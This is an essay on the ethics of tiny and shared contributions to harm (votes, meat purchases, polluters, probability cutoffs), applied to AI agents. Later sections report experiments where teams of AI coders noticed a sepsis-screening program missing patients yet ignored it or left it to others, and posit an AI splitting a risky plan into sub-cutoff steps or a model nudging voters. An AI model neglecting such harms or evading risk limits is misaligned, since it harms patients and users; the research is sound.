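The row with 10⁻⁹⁰ is the least realistic, because nobody can predict other people's votes that precisely. A poll that puts the better candidate on 51% might easily be wrong by two points. If the voter thinks any probability between 0.49 and 0.53 is equally likely, the chance of a tie is about 1 in 40,000. Allowing for a small polling error raises that chance by a factor of more than 10⁸⁵. So a calculation that makes a vote in a close election practically worthless probably relies on false precision. Isaacs and colleagues accept an argument by Barnett that in competitive elections the chance of deciding the result is often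 greater than one divided by the number of voters. But if every reliable poll puts one candidate on 60%, the voter can be almost sure of making no difference.

### Buffers in the supply chain

Peter Singer and Alastair Norcross used reasoning like Kagan's to argue that the expected effect of buying a chicken is about the same as the average effect. Budolfson (2018) replies in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences* that the existence of thresholds isn't enough to establish this.

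In his counterexample, a man called Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of each month. For many years he has sold between 14,000 and 16,000 a month, and his neighbour burns the rest in a stove. If he ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 for the next one. On Kagan's reasoning, each customer seems to have a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing Richard to print 5,000 more shirts. But a customer who knows Richard's habits can be nearly certain that the month's sales won't total exactly 18,001, so the expected effect of buying a shirt is practically zero.

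Budolfson thinks the meat trade works in much the same way. Wholesalers and supermarkets, for instance, sell out-of-date meat to dog-food plants, and slack like this at each stage acts as a *buffer* that absorbs small changes in demand. He says the buffers needn't be large as long as they are reliable. Even if one purchase did raise the price of cattle by a cent, ranchers would hardly respond, because they tend to raise as many animals as they can afford to feed and accept whatever price they get.

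Budolfson is right about Richard, and so about the logic of the argument, but it is less clear that he is right about meat. Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, answers that buffers move thresholds farther apart rather than removing them. A purchase then has a smaller chance of triggering a change, but the change will usually be larger. Hedden also thinks that Budolfson looks only at the short run. A rancher may keep the same number of cattle this year whatever happens to prices, but lower profits leave less money for next year's herd. They may also deter new ranchers or lead existing ones to switch to sheep.

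Hedden also points out that Richard's customer knows both how many shirts he usually sells and how many sales would make him print more, while people who buy chickens know neither. Hedden doubts that even industry experts could say where the thresholds are, especially over the long run. Knowing that buffers exist isn't enough to know how far away the next threshold is. Hedden allows one exception. If a producer sets up the business so that sales stay far from any threshold, whatever the sales turn out to be, customers could know that their purchases are unlikely to matter without knowing any of the numbers. Richard may do this, but an industry with many independent producers probably can't.

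Chappell makes a related reply in the blog post *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), arguing that buffers help Budolfson's argument only if demand is stable or predictable. People considering giving up meat for moral reasons have some reason to expect that others may soon do the same, and they can't be confident about how many. In the T-shirt case, the expected effect of a purchase is very sensitive to this kind of uncertainty. Suppose a customer's uncertainty about Richard's other sales follows a bell curve centred on 15,000. With a standard deviation of 500, the expected effect of buying a shirt is about 0.00000006 of a shirt. With a standard deviation of 1,000, it is about 0.02, more than 300,000 times as much. That is still well below one shirt, but a customer who is slightly overconfident about demand will greatly underestimate the effect.

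The reply by Isaacs and colleagues is the most convincing, because they start from evidence about what happens when demand changes. They cite an estimate that if Americans bought a million more chickens, farms would produce about 760,000 more. The increase is less than a million because higher demand raises prices, which leads some other people to buy less. The total is the sum of the effects of adding the purchases one at a time, so the average effect is about 0.76 chickens per purchase. A single purchase could have a negligible expected effect only if it differed greatly from most of the others.

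They doubt that it does. A million extra chickens in a week, spread across the country, would be fewer than three per supermarket. It would be strange if three more sales in one shop, or a few sales in distant cities, greatly changed the effect of the next sale. Their other argument allows for production that jumps at widely separated thresholds. Suppose a customer is 95% sure that Americans will eat between 9.58 and 9.62 billion chickens this year, which is more than most customers know. That range is 40 million chickens wide, so the customer can't tell how close actual demand is to a threshold. On these assumptions, they calculate that one purchase increases expected production by at least 0.68 of a chicken.

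They also answer the worry that a long supply chain loses the effect of a single sale. If shops sent their orders by carrier pigeon and wholesalers passed them on to farms by skywriting, and each method worked only 10% of the time, just 1% of changes in demand would reach a farm. This would cut the expected effect of one purchase to a hundredth, and the effect of a million purchases by the same proportion. If farms do respond to a million purchases, the chain can't be losing nearly all of the information about each one.

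A similar point applies to Budolfson's claim that turning off the lights at home has essentially no expected effect on how much power a grid produces. He says this is partly because the saving disappears among the insignificant digits when the company adds up its meter readings. Suppose the company records its total in whole units, and a household saves a tenth of a unit. If nobody knows how close the unrounded total was to the next whole number, the saving has a 1 in 10 chance of lowering the recorded total by one unit. The expected change is a tenth of a unit, exactly what the household saved. Rounding the total therefore causes much less error than rounding each household's saving to zero before adding.

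The exact figure for chickens may not matter much. Hedden notes that if a chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating 100 chickens, an expected effect of about 0.01 of a chicken per chicken bought is enough to make buying one wrong. To illustrate how little one customer matters, the philosopher Andrew Chignell imagined a restaurant chain whose monthly sales had stayed between two thresholds for ten years. Isaacs and colleagues calculate that even in this case, the expected effect is more than 0.08 of a chicken for each chicken eaten, though a longer record of steady sales would lower it.

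An AI that manages a shop's stock, unlike the shop's customers, may know exactly how many chickens the shop has sold and when it will order more. As Hedden points out, when an agent learns more about the thresholds, the expected effect of most acts falls towards zero, but the expected effect of an act right at a threshold rises. If the AI knows that 24 out of 25 sales don't trigger an order, it can count each of those as harmless, but it must then count the remaining sale as causing 25 deaths. If it instead assessed that sale at the average of one death per sale, it would count only one of the 25 deaths.

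### Two drivers

In *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, Nefsky raises a different problem for expected effects. She describes Ms. Lavish, who heats an indoor pool, often flies on holiday and drives her SUV along a scenic highway most Sundays. Ms. Green lives in a tiny apartment without air conditioning, mostly walks, cycles or takes public transport, and occasionally drives an old Toyota to the woods to hike. Nefsky supposes that one of Green's drives produces the same emissions and pleasure as one of Lavish's, so the two drives have the same expected benefits and harms.

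If the expected harm of a drive is too small to outweigh the pleasure, Lavish does nothing wrong on any Sunday. If it is large enough, Green acts wrongly by going hiking. Nefsky finds both verdicts implausible. Adding up a whole year's drives doesn't resolve the dilemma, because under a standard expected-utility theory the set can't be wrong unless at least some of the drives in it are wrong.

It is unclear which side of the dilemma applies. Budolfson argues that if one drive pushed emissions over some threshold, somebody else's emissions would have done so an instant later. The philosopher John Broome replies that the atmosphere is chaotic, so even an instant's delay could change where a storm strikes. But as Nefsky says, a random disturbance is as likely to prevent a storm as to cause one. She thinks a better reply is that global emissions may one day peak exactly at a threshold, in which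 case every drive before the peak would have made a difference. In *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, Venkatesh (2023) reports Broome's estimate that a drive in an SUV does about $1 of expected harm, and argues that the true figure is lower if other people emit some of what one person saves. On these figures, both women may drive whenever they would get more than a dollar's worth of enjoyment from it.

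Nefsky's own solution is an *imperfect obligation*, which requires people to keep their emissions low enough over time but doesn't forbid any particular drive. Lavish violates it and Green doesn't, which fits most people's intuitions. But Nefsky admits that her argument probably won't persuade someone who already accepts expected utility. Such a person can say that equal emissions do equal expected harm, and that Lavish is worse because she drives far more often. The dilemma is about which acts to call wrong, not how much harm they do, so it gives an AI no reason to discount the expected harm of Lavish's drive or Green's. An AI that followed Nefsky's rule would still have to keep a running total of emissions, including those from drives that the rule permits.

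Chappell's 2020 post answers another of Nefsky's cases, in which a thousand torturers share one victim. Each adds only a fifth of a barely perceptible difference to the pain, and each gets a back massage for taking part. Expected utility reasoning seems to permit each of them to take part. Chappell replies that if every massage outweighs the pain its recipient causes, then the massages together outweigh all the pain. The case may still seem horrible, but the objection is to letting many small pleasures outweigh one person's agony, and it would be just as strong if one torturer caused all the pain.

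### Ignoring chances below a cutoff

An agent could avoid most of these calculations by rounding every probability below some cutoff to zero. People who assess medical and environmental risks often recommend something like this. Barrington argues that this approach goes wrong even when the cutoff is extremely low, because which possibilities the agent ignores depends on how someone divides them up.

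In one of his examples, two military commanders, Boris and Doris, want to test the same kind of missile. They have an absolute duty not to kill civilians but may ignore any outcome with a probability below 0.003. Each missile has a 0.004 chance of malfunctioning. If Boris's malfunctions, it will hit a building with 100 people in it, so he may not test it. If Doris's malfunctions, it will hit one of two buildings, which contain 99 and 101 people, each with an overall probability of 0.002. Both outcomes are below the cutoff, so Doris ignores them and tests her missile, although it is just as likely to kill about 100 people. By dividing the possible outcomes finely enough, an agent could ignore a risk of any size.

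Lowering the cutoff whenever someone divides the possibilities more finely doesn't help either. Barrington imagines a third commander, Morris, whose missile has a slightly less than 0.003 chance of malfunctioning, which he may ignore. But suppose he will also win one of many different prizes if the test succeeds. With enough prizes, each successful outcome also has a probability below 0.003, and Morris would have to ignore everything that could happen. If the cutoff is lowered to include the prizes, he must also consider the malfunction. He may therefore test the missile without a prize but not with one, even though a prize only makes the test more attractive.

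An agent can also split a risk into separate acts. Suppose an AI ignores chances below 1 in 1,000 and carries out a plan in 20 steps, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing a disaster. It ignores the risk at every step, even though the plan's total risk is about 1%, well above the cutoff. The AI needn't intend to get around the cutoff, since most large projects consist of small steps.

Comparing the total chance of harm, rather than the chance of each detailed outcome, with the cutoff would deal with the case of Boris and Doris. Barrington suggests such a change but points out that any agent who counts small chances as zero will also ignore differences between them. In another of his examples, a clinician ignores risks below 1 in 500,000. An ordinary dose of a vaccine has a 1 in 100 million chance of killing the patient. Adding a certain chemical turns the dose bright pink and raises the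 risk to 1 in a million. The clinician counts both risks as zero and so has no reason to prefer the safer dose.

The difference is tiny for one patient, but suppose clinicians everywhere use the same cutoff and vaccinate 300 million people. About three patients will die if they all get the ordinary dose, and about 300 if they all get the pink one. Every clinician can correctly say that their patient's risk was below the cutoff. Barrington mentions a related argument by the philosopher Kosonen that a risk might be small enough to ignore for each person but too great to ignore for the group. Someone who accepts this could have to say that an option is better for every individual but worse overall.

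Ignoring a possibility can spoil other decisions too. Barrington imagines someone who has promised not to play the trumpet when a housemate is at home. The chance that he is at home is only 1 in 365, which is below this person's cutoff. A rich friend offers to pay the trumpeter $1 billion if the housemate is at home, in return for one cent if he isn't. The trumpeter refuses because they have already decided to treat the housemate being at home as impossible.

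### Why anyone would want a cutoff

Despite these problems, there is a strong reason to want a cutoff. Without one, very small chances of enormous benefits can dominate every decision. Barrington retells a story by Nick Bostrom in which a mugger asks the philosopher Pascal for his wallet and promises a huge reward in return. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, so the mugger keeps raising the offer, eventually to 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life. If Pascal gives the promise even a tiny probability and maximizes expected value, he hands over the wallet, and he'll do the same for anyone who promises enough.

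The St. Petersburg game has a similar structure without any dishonesty. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the player gets $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. Three-quarters of games pay $4 or less. But each possible length of game adds $1 to the expected payment (½ × $2, ¼ × $4, and so on), so the expected payment is infinite. Someone who maximized expected money would pay any price to play, while someone who ignored very long runs of tails would pay only a modest amount.

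The problem also arises in charitable giving. *Summary*, Harris's short account of a paper by Hayden Wilkinson, describes a choice about where to give £1,500. One charity distributes mosquito nets and will probably save a life with the money. The other aims to create computer simulations of brains so that valuable lives can continue indefinitely. This is probably physically impossible, but it would do so much good if it worked that its expected value could be higher. An AI that maximized expected value might put all its resources into projects like the second.

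A cutoff has its own problems. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory of uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features. A *reckless* theory recommends giving up any certain benefit for an arbitrarily small chance of a sufficiently enormous one. A *timid* theory permits passing up an arbitrarily large potential gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. A theory that is neither must deny that "better than" is transitive. Francis's *Summary* of their paper gives everyday examples. It would be timid to let yourself run out of toilet paper for fear of being hit by a car on the way to the shops, and reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark to pay for a party because you might win the lottery tomorrow.

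A chain of offers shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose someone has a prize for certain and can exchange it for a 99% chance of a prize ten times as good. Each further offer multiplies the chance by 0.99 and the value of the prize by ten. Every exchange looks like a good deal, but after 2,000 of them the chance of getting anything is about 1 in 540 million. If each step is an improvement and "better than" is transitive, this final gamble is better than the original certain prize, which seems reckless. Someone who ignores chances below a cutoff refuses the offer that would take the chance from just above the cutoff to just below it, no matter how good the prize is, which is timid.

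Wilkinson calls the willingness to accept such long shots fanaticism. *In defence of fanaticism* argues that the alternatives are worse, though most people would treat fanaticism as a reason to reject a theory. People who reject fanaticism have to turn down some attractive trades like those in the chain. They must also either rank pairs of gambles with the same structure inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. Often they will fail to rank gambles as they already know they would if they learned more.

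Wilkinson's oddest objection to people who refuse to let tiny chances of enormous value decide their choices is that those choices may then depend on distant events that nothing they do will affect. For example, if a theory limits how much value the world's history can contain, extra good counts for less as the total approaches the limit, so how good a gamble is today could depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Wilkinson defends this argument against objections by Russell and Goodsell in a later paper, *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

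These arguments seem to show that no theory will fit all our intuitions about tiny chances. But they don't support the high cutoffs people might use for everyday risks. Someone worried about muggers could choose a cutoff as low as one in 10³⁰, which would still count Parfit's 1 in 100 million vote and the pink vaccine. The cutoff would have to apply to the total chance of a benefit or harm, because a computer can describe almost any future in so much detail that each exact version is less likely than one in 10³⁰. It also wouldn't stop a slightly more believable mugger, with a one in 10²⁹ chance of telling the truth, who could promise more.

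A single cutoff also misses a difference between a vote and a mugger's promise. When a million people each run an independent one-in-a-million risk of killing someone, at least one of them probably will. If a million muggers each promised 1,000 quadrillion happy days, probably none would keep the promise. An agent could therefore ignore a chance only if it stayed tiny when added up over everyone in the same position. This rule would exclude the clinicians' mistake and still let Pascal refuse the mugger. But it would be timid right at the cutoff, and somebody would have to decide which people count as in the same position.

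## When many agents each play a small part

In cases of *overdetermination*, the outcome would have been the same if any single agent had acted differently. If an agent knows it is in such a case, the expected effect of its act is zero, however bad the combined result of everyone's acts. Suppose five companies each have an AI that runs a factory beside a river. Untreated waste from any three factories will kill the fish, and all five AIs discharge it. Each AI can truthfully report that the fish would have died anyway. If each AI counts only its own marginal contribution, the total harm counted is zero, even though their combined waste killed the fish.

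### Two people shoot at once

Parfit imagines that two people, X and Y, shoot and kill him. Neither shot shortens his life, because the other would have killed him anyway. In *Reasons and Persons*, he still thought that each of them acts wrongly, because each shot is "one of a set of acts that together harm other people".

It is hard to say who belongs to such a set. If X, Y and a passer-by had all acted differently, the victim would have lived, but the passer-by did nothing wrong. Parfit therefore counted only the smallest set of acts without which the victim would have escaped harm. That set includes X's and Y's acts but not the passer-by's. But suppose it takes two bullets to kill the victim and three people fire. He would have lived if any two of them had not fired, so there are three smallest sets, and the rule gives no way to choose between them. Nefsky points out in *Fairness, Participation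 and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* that Parfit's principles also leave out acts too small to make a difference, which were the acts he most wanted to include. Parfit admitted this in 1986.

*The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* suggests a way to condemn the shooters without relying on their membership in a group. Each bullet is among the causes of the death, even though the death doesn't depend on it. X's shot may be wrong because of its tendency to cause a death, which it would have whether or not Y was there. On this view, what an act causes is a separate question from what difference it makes, and an act can be wrong because of what it causes. Each AI by the river would have to report that its waste was among the causes of the fish kill.

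### What each ought to do and what all ought to do

Parfit's 1988 retraction depends on the difference between what an agent ought to do given all the facts and what it ought to do given the evidence. He imagined ten miners trapped by a flood in one of two shafts, with equal evidence for each. Closing the first of three gates saves all ten if they are in shaft A and nobody if they are in shaft B. Closing the second does the reverse, and closing the third saves nine wherever they are. Closing either of the first two saves five people in expectation, so the rescuers ought to close the third, although someone who knew where the miners were would choose differently. Parfit thought people should go by the evidence when deciding what to do.

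He then compared the shooters with a case from the philosopher Donald Regan, in which two people must choose without communicating.

| What the two people do | The two shooters | Regan's case |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose the worse act | The victim dies | Second-best result |
| Only one of them switches | The victim dies | Bad result |
| Both switch | The victim lives | Best result |

When both choose the worse act, neither could have done better alone, but they could have done better together. So each acts rightly, given all the facts, even though they act wrongly together. Parfit saw no contradiction in this, since two people can be weak individually and still be strong together. He thought a theory need only guide each person's own choice, because only individuals make decisions.

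Parfit pictured better outcomes as higher ground. The shooters are in what he called a "Flat Valley", where one person changing course alone makes the outcome neither better nor worse. Each shooter therefore loses nothing by holding back, and doing so could help bring about the better outcome, so each ought to hold back if there is any chance that enough others will too. In Regan's case, the two people are on a lower peak, where switching alone makes things worse, so each has to predict what the other will do.

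On this view, the shooters act wrongly in most versions of the story. If they fire at the same moment by coincidence, each has reason to believe that his shot will kill. If they agreed beforehand to shoot, each made the other's shot more likely by agreeing. The exception is something like a firing squad, whose members make no agreement but are certain that the others will fire. Parfit could judge them only by their motives. They might deserve blame, for instance, if they shoot to shield one another from responsibility for the death.

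Real polluters are rarely so certain what the others will do. Suppose it costs $1,000 for one factory to treat its waste, and saving the fish is worth $1 million. An AI running one of the factories ought to treat its waste if there is more than a 1 in 1,000 chance that exactly two of the other four factories will discharge theirs. If it knows that all four will, treating its own waste costs $1,000 and saves no fish. Parfit's retraction seems right about what a single agent should do in that situation, but following it does not save the fish.

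Parfit still saw one practical use for thinking about groups. A driver among his Harmless Polluters may feel little sympathy for the people affected, and it may help to remember that the drivers together do great harm. Parfit called such an aid a "Moral Microscope", a term he borrowed from the philosopher C. D. Broad.

### Helping, taking part and organizing

Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, restates Nefsky's test for when an act can help without making a difference. Applied to harms, the test gives people a reason not to do something if it could be part of what causes the harm and the harm might still be avoided partly because too few people do it. Applied to benefits, it gives them a reason to pour their pints into Parfit's water cart, as long as the result is still open. In a variant by Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact,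 and Your Instrumental Significance*, a perfectly reliable machine will fill the cart whatever anyone does, so pouring in a pint helps nobody and this reason disappears.

The obvious objection is that the reason also disappears for someone who joins in a harm that is already certain. Nefsky replies that she is asking how morality can steer people away from causing a harm they could still avoid. She treats why anyone should stay out of an inevitable harm as a separate question, which arises even when only two people are involved, as in the case of the two shooters. She admits to feeling that even the last of the Harmless Torturers has some reason not to press the button. Her reply is fair, but it means her account doesn't explain what is wrong with the second shot.

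In 2020, the philosophers Wieland and van Oeveren proposed an account of harms caused by a physical quantity, such as greenhouse gas in the air. On their view, people take part in such a harm if they add to that quantity and enough others do too, even if they don't intend to take part and their own addition makes no difference. They hold that people have a reason not to act if acting would make them part of a group that harms others, and a reason to act if the group benefits others.

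Nefsky objects with a story about two starving hikers and a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 each. One passer-by has a $5 bill, another has a $10 bill and a third has only a quarter. The bills are enough for three bars, and adding the quarter isn't enough for a fourth. Under the definition, putting in the quarter would count as taking part in feeding the hikers, but it is hard to see any moral reason to do it. A person with a pint of water could also take part by adding one drop to the cart and keeping the rest.

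In a later paper, *Participation and Degrees*, Wieland (2021) argues that the reason against joining a group is stronger the more likely the group is to cause harm. He bases this reason on the attitudes people express by joining. He imagines thousands of people on a clifftop who are paid to push off a boulder by someone whose sunlight it blocks, though it will crush a crowd below. Someone who joins when enough people are already pushing makes no difference, but Wieland thinks this is when the reason not to push is strongest. Most people would probably agree that taking the money is wrong.

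Nefsky doubts that adding to a quantity is what expresses the bad attitude. In another of her cases, two villains raise the water in a canal to drown a man who can't swim, and a rescuer jumps in after him. The rescuer's body raises the water very slightly, so by the definition the rescuer takes part in the drowning, but nobody would say this shows a lack of concern. The person who pushes the boulder for money does show a lack of concern, but the willingness to be paid for a killing seems to be what is wrong there, which is close to Parfit's point about motives.

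Kahn starts from what would prevent such harms. In her example, 20 people release one chemical into a lake, 30 release a second and 40 release a third. Each chemical is harmless alone, but together they produce a gas that kills six people. Parfit's smallest-set rule would require only the 20 to hold back. Kahn finds that unfair to the 20. The rule is also fragile, because six people die if even one of the 20 disobeys. She prefers a duty of restraint, based on Nefsky's test, that applies to all 90.

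A calculation partly supports her. Suppose each person has a 95% chance of obeying, independently of the others. If the rule applies only to the 20, there is about a 36% chance that all of them obey. If it applies to all 90, there is about a 56% chance that at least one chemical stays out of the lake entirely. That is better, but the six people still die in nearly half of cases.

This is one reason Kahn thinks people's main duty is to organize to create or reform an authority, usually a government, that can prevent the harm. An authority can give different people different tasks and divide the burden among them. People are also more likely to obey when they fear a penalty and expect others to obey too. Organizing may take too long when the harm is close. Kahn answers that the duty of restraint applies in the meantime, as long as restraint could still prevent the harm.

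| What the account appeals to | If the harm is still avoidable | If the harm is already certain |
|---|---|---|
| Membership of a harmful group | The act is wrong | The act is wrong |
| The act's own expected effect | Wrong if the chance of making a difference is worth the cost of holding back | Not wrong because of its effects |
| Helping | There is a reason to hold back | This reason disappears |
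| Taking part, in degrees | The reason grows with the chance of harm | The reason is strongest |
| Restraint and organizing | Hold back, and organize | Organize to prevent the next harm |

An AI by the river that kept back its waste because it did not want to take part would not contribute to the harm, but the fish would still die if the other four discharged theirs. Only an arrangement among several of the AIs could save the fish.

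### AI agents that share a task

Experiments with AI agents show that a group can neglect a harm that one member could have prevented. An AI agent here is a language model that can use software tools, for example to run code or send messages. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five of Anthropic's Claude models act as safely in teams as they do alone.

In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions described a missed case as fatal and set two goals: to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average, so the agents had to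 decide how far to sacrifice one goal for the other.

In one setup, a single agent did all the work. In the basic team, a manager divided the work among eight coders, and all nine agents ran on the same model. The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview (the most capable model), 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

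Srinivasan and colleagues blame much of this on diffusion of responsibility. They had another model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, whether any noticed that it was missing patients, and whether any tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, for example, all three behaviours were rarer in teams. Coders tended to keep to their own part of the program, and some who saw the problem ignored it, explained it away or left it to someone else. Across the five models, a single agent caught 24 percentage points more cases than a team, but the gap fell to 4 points once the analysis allowed for these three behaviours. The researchers didn't control the behaviours directly, so this doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

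Unlike the harm in Parfit's case of the shooters, the harm here wasn't inevitable. A coder who tested the whole program and corrected it could have saved patients. The coders' situation was more like one that Parfit described at the end of his 1988 draft. Someone shipwrecked with a single child knows that the child's fate depends on them. When many children need help and many people could help any of them, nobody is uniquely responsible for any one child, and people feel much less urgency. Parfit thought this made no moral difference.

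In the coders' defense, people often want an AI agent to keep to its assigned task. An agent that rewrites its colleagues' work whenever it disagrees with them can also do harm.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried many remedies. Having agents review each other's work didn't close the gap, even with instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system didn't close it either. A group chat recovered 54 of the nearly 60 points lost with Mythos Preview but did nothing for Opus 4.6. Making one coder the safety lead, with responsibility for the finished program and authority to change any file, helped more, though results were uneven with two of the models. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager. Across the five models, teams with both caught 32 points more of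 the cases than the basic team.

The specification seems to have worked differently from the lead. It didn't make agents test the program more often, and the researchers infer that it made each coder more cautious about its own part.

The gap was smaller in the second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview did only 3 points worse in a team, and the other models did 12 to 17 points worse. The combined remedy again worked best, but diffusion of responsibility clearly helped explain the gap only for Opus 4.7. So diffusion of responsibility is one cause of unsafe teamwork, but probably not the only one.

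Discussion can also change what a group finds acceptable. In 2025, *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* compared the moral judgements six models made alone with those they made after discussion in groups of two or three. When a dilemma involved directly harming one person to benefit others, all six models rated the harm as more acceptable in a group. This is another reason not to assume that more agents will protect individuals better, though it is a different effect from leaving the work to someone else.

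### AI agents that share a resource

The agents in those teams had a common goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each served a different user while drawing on the same limited resource. It compared these agents with a single coordinator that served everyone, using five models and 77 scenarios.

In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a nightly budget of tokens, the units of text that AI models process. The budget was too small for all their jobs, some of which mattered more than others. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result, compared with 30% for a team whose members could message each other and 7% for a team without messages. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32%, 12% and 2%.

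Many agents did nothing. In Sonnet 5 teams with 4 members, 66% of the agents acted at least once, but in teams with 16 members only 10% did. With GPT-5.6-sol, the share was 82% in the smaller teams and 25% in the larger ones. The scenarios differed between team sizes, so size may not explain the whole drop. Adding a lead to direct the others improved the Claude teams at every size. With instructions to rank jobs by value, teams with a lead beat the coordinator when there were 4 or 8 users.

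Teams don't always need a coordinator. In another setting, agents had to find urgent appointments for patients at a fully booked clinic, which meant rescheduling less urgent patients. When information about a patient arrived in several calls, Opus 5 teams succeeded 70% of the time and the coordinator 85%. For 80% of the patients these teams failed, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end. Paliskara and colleagues then told every agent not to pass urgent patients on to any alternative, to act on information from other callers and to book before ending the call. Across all the clinic scenarios, these instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 71% to 95%, compared with 84% for the coordinator.

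In a third setting, where agents arranged group meals and trips, having a lead agent made almost no difference. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 episodes unchanged, 45.5% succeeded, and when they allowed only a lead to place the order, 47.4% did. The episodes usually failed because an agent placed the order before reading the others' messages. Blocking the order until the agent had read them raised the success rate to 73.1%.

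Similar agents can also crowd together when they ought to spread out. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 GPT agents choose between two roads. With one added sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, nearly all the agents took the same road. Average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. In Parfit's terms, these agents were on a slope, meaning that each could have done better even if the others did not change roads.

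Giving similar agents a reason to act differently can help. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) gave groups of nine agents a record of shared capacity and counted how many of eight jobs they completed. Agents running on the model Sol completed 6.00 jobs on average. The average rose to 7.25 when each agent also received a different number, but fell to 5.12 when all nine received the same number. Different numbers helped Gemini agents too, but Haiku agents all made the same choice in every condition.

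*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) tried a moral argument instead. Groups of language-model agents shared resources that would collapse if overused, such as a lake full of fish. Most models of the time failed, and even the best kept the resource going in fewer than 54% of runs. Groups did better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone took more than a sustainable amount. Parfit warned that asking "What if everyone did that?" can be disastrous if it leads people to ignore what others will in fact do. The question probably worked here because the agents were alike and faced the same choice every month.

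### Which account the remedies resemble

Most of the successful remedies resemble Kahn's proposal to organize. Experimenters gave one agent authority over the result or gave every agent the same specific procedure, as a government does for its citizens. Telling each coder that it was responsible for everything failed, and that approach relied on separate individual efforts. The clinic instructions also went to every agent, but they specified exactly what to do.

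Parfit's later view and Kahn's can explain equally well why a safety lead works. A lead cannot assume that someone else will test the program, so its own act clearly makes a difference, as it does for the person shipwrecked with one child. The prompt about everyone taking too many fish is closer to Parfit's Moral Microscope. None of the remedies depended on agents caring about taking part in a harm as such, so the experiments give the participation view little support, though they don't refute it as a view about right and wrong.

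The experiments fall short of Kahn's proposal in one respect. She thinks that individuals have a duty to set up an authority where none exists, but the experimenters chose the leads and wrote the procedures themselves. Paliskara and colleagues point out that nobody can count on having a lead in workspaces that different users share. The agents with the token budget could message each other, so they had a way to agree on which jobs should come first. In the teams of sixteen, most of the Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-sol agents never acted.

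## When one system makes the same choice for millions

When several agents cause a harm together, each can say that the outcome depended on the others. The developer of an AI model that answers 100 million people can't say this so easily, because one model gives all the answers. The argument runs as follows:

1. Every copy of a model uses the same *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, which determine how it responds.
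2. So if the model tends to respond in a certain way in one conversation, it will tend to do so in every similar conversation.
3. Whoever trains and releases the model therefore chooses a *policy*, a rule for responding to every case of a kind, and not just one response.
4. The effect of choosing a policy is the total effect of all the responses that follow from it.
5. So the fact that each response has a tiny effect is no reason to treat the effect of the policy as tiny.

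Each of Parfit's thousand Harmless Torturers presses the button once and can't stop the other 999, which gives him an excuse, though perhaps a bad one. Suppose one torturer presses it a thousand times. No single press makes any victim's pain noticeably worse, but he causes all of the agony and could prevent all of it. He would be no less responsible if he built a device to press the button for him. A developer is in much the same position. Even if the developer never intended the disposition, and it perhaps arose from training on users' average approval, the developer can look for it and correct it.

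The difference is especially large in elections. In the earlier example of a million voters and an imprecise poll, one extra vote had about a 1 in 40,000 chance of deciding the result. Suppose 200,000 of those voters ask the same model about the candidates, and its answers lead 1% of them to switch to the candidate it favours. Those 2,000 switched votes would have about a 1 in 20 chance of changing the result, even though no single conversation would look important.

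Unlike the developer, a single copy of the model can change only its own response. On Parfit's later view, an agent should consider the expected effects of its own act, so the copy would count only its own small effect. Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should also take credit or blame for the similar choices its copies make. The developer doesn't need to settle this, because training changes all the copies at once.

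### How alike the copies are

The second step of the argument is the easiest to doubt, because models usually choose their words partly at random and can answer the same message differently. Over many conversations, though, this randomness hardly affects how many answers are harmful. If a model gives a harmful answer 30% of the time, 100 million similar conversations will produce about 30 million harmful answers, and chance will rarely change that total by more than 10,000.

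Context matters more, because a model may respond differently in another language, late in a long conversation, or under instructions from a company that uses it. In the experiment with two roads, adding one sentence sent nearly all 50 GPT agents down the same road, so the agents acted very alike in the same context and were very sensitive to a change in it. A developer therefore can't assume that a fault found in one conversation affects every user, or that a fault missing from its tests affects nobody. If testers read 1,000 randomly chosen conversations and find no fault, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, or 300,000 out of 100 million conversations.

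Several companies also share the market, so a user who gets no answer from one model may get one from another. This reduces the effect of refusing a dangerous request, but not the effect of wasting a user's time, which is lost whatever other companies' models do. Where a harm depends on several companies' models, a developer is roughly in the position of one of the five factories by the river, which is still very different from being one voter among a million.

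### Thirty seconds a day

Suppose a model shows each of 100 million users one safety warning a day, and the warning takes 30 seconds to read. Together the users lose 3 billion seconds a day, or about 95 years. Each user loses about three hours a year, which few would notice.

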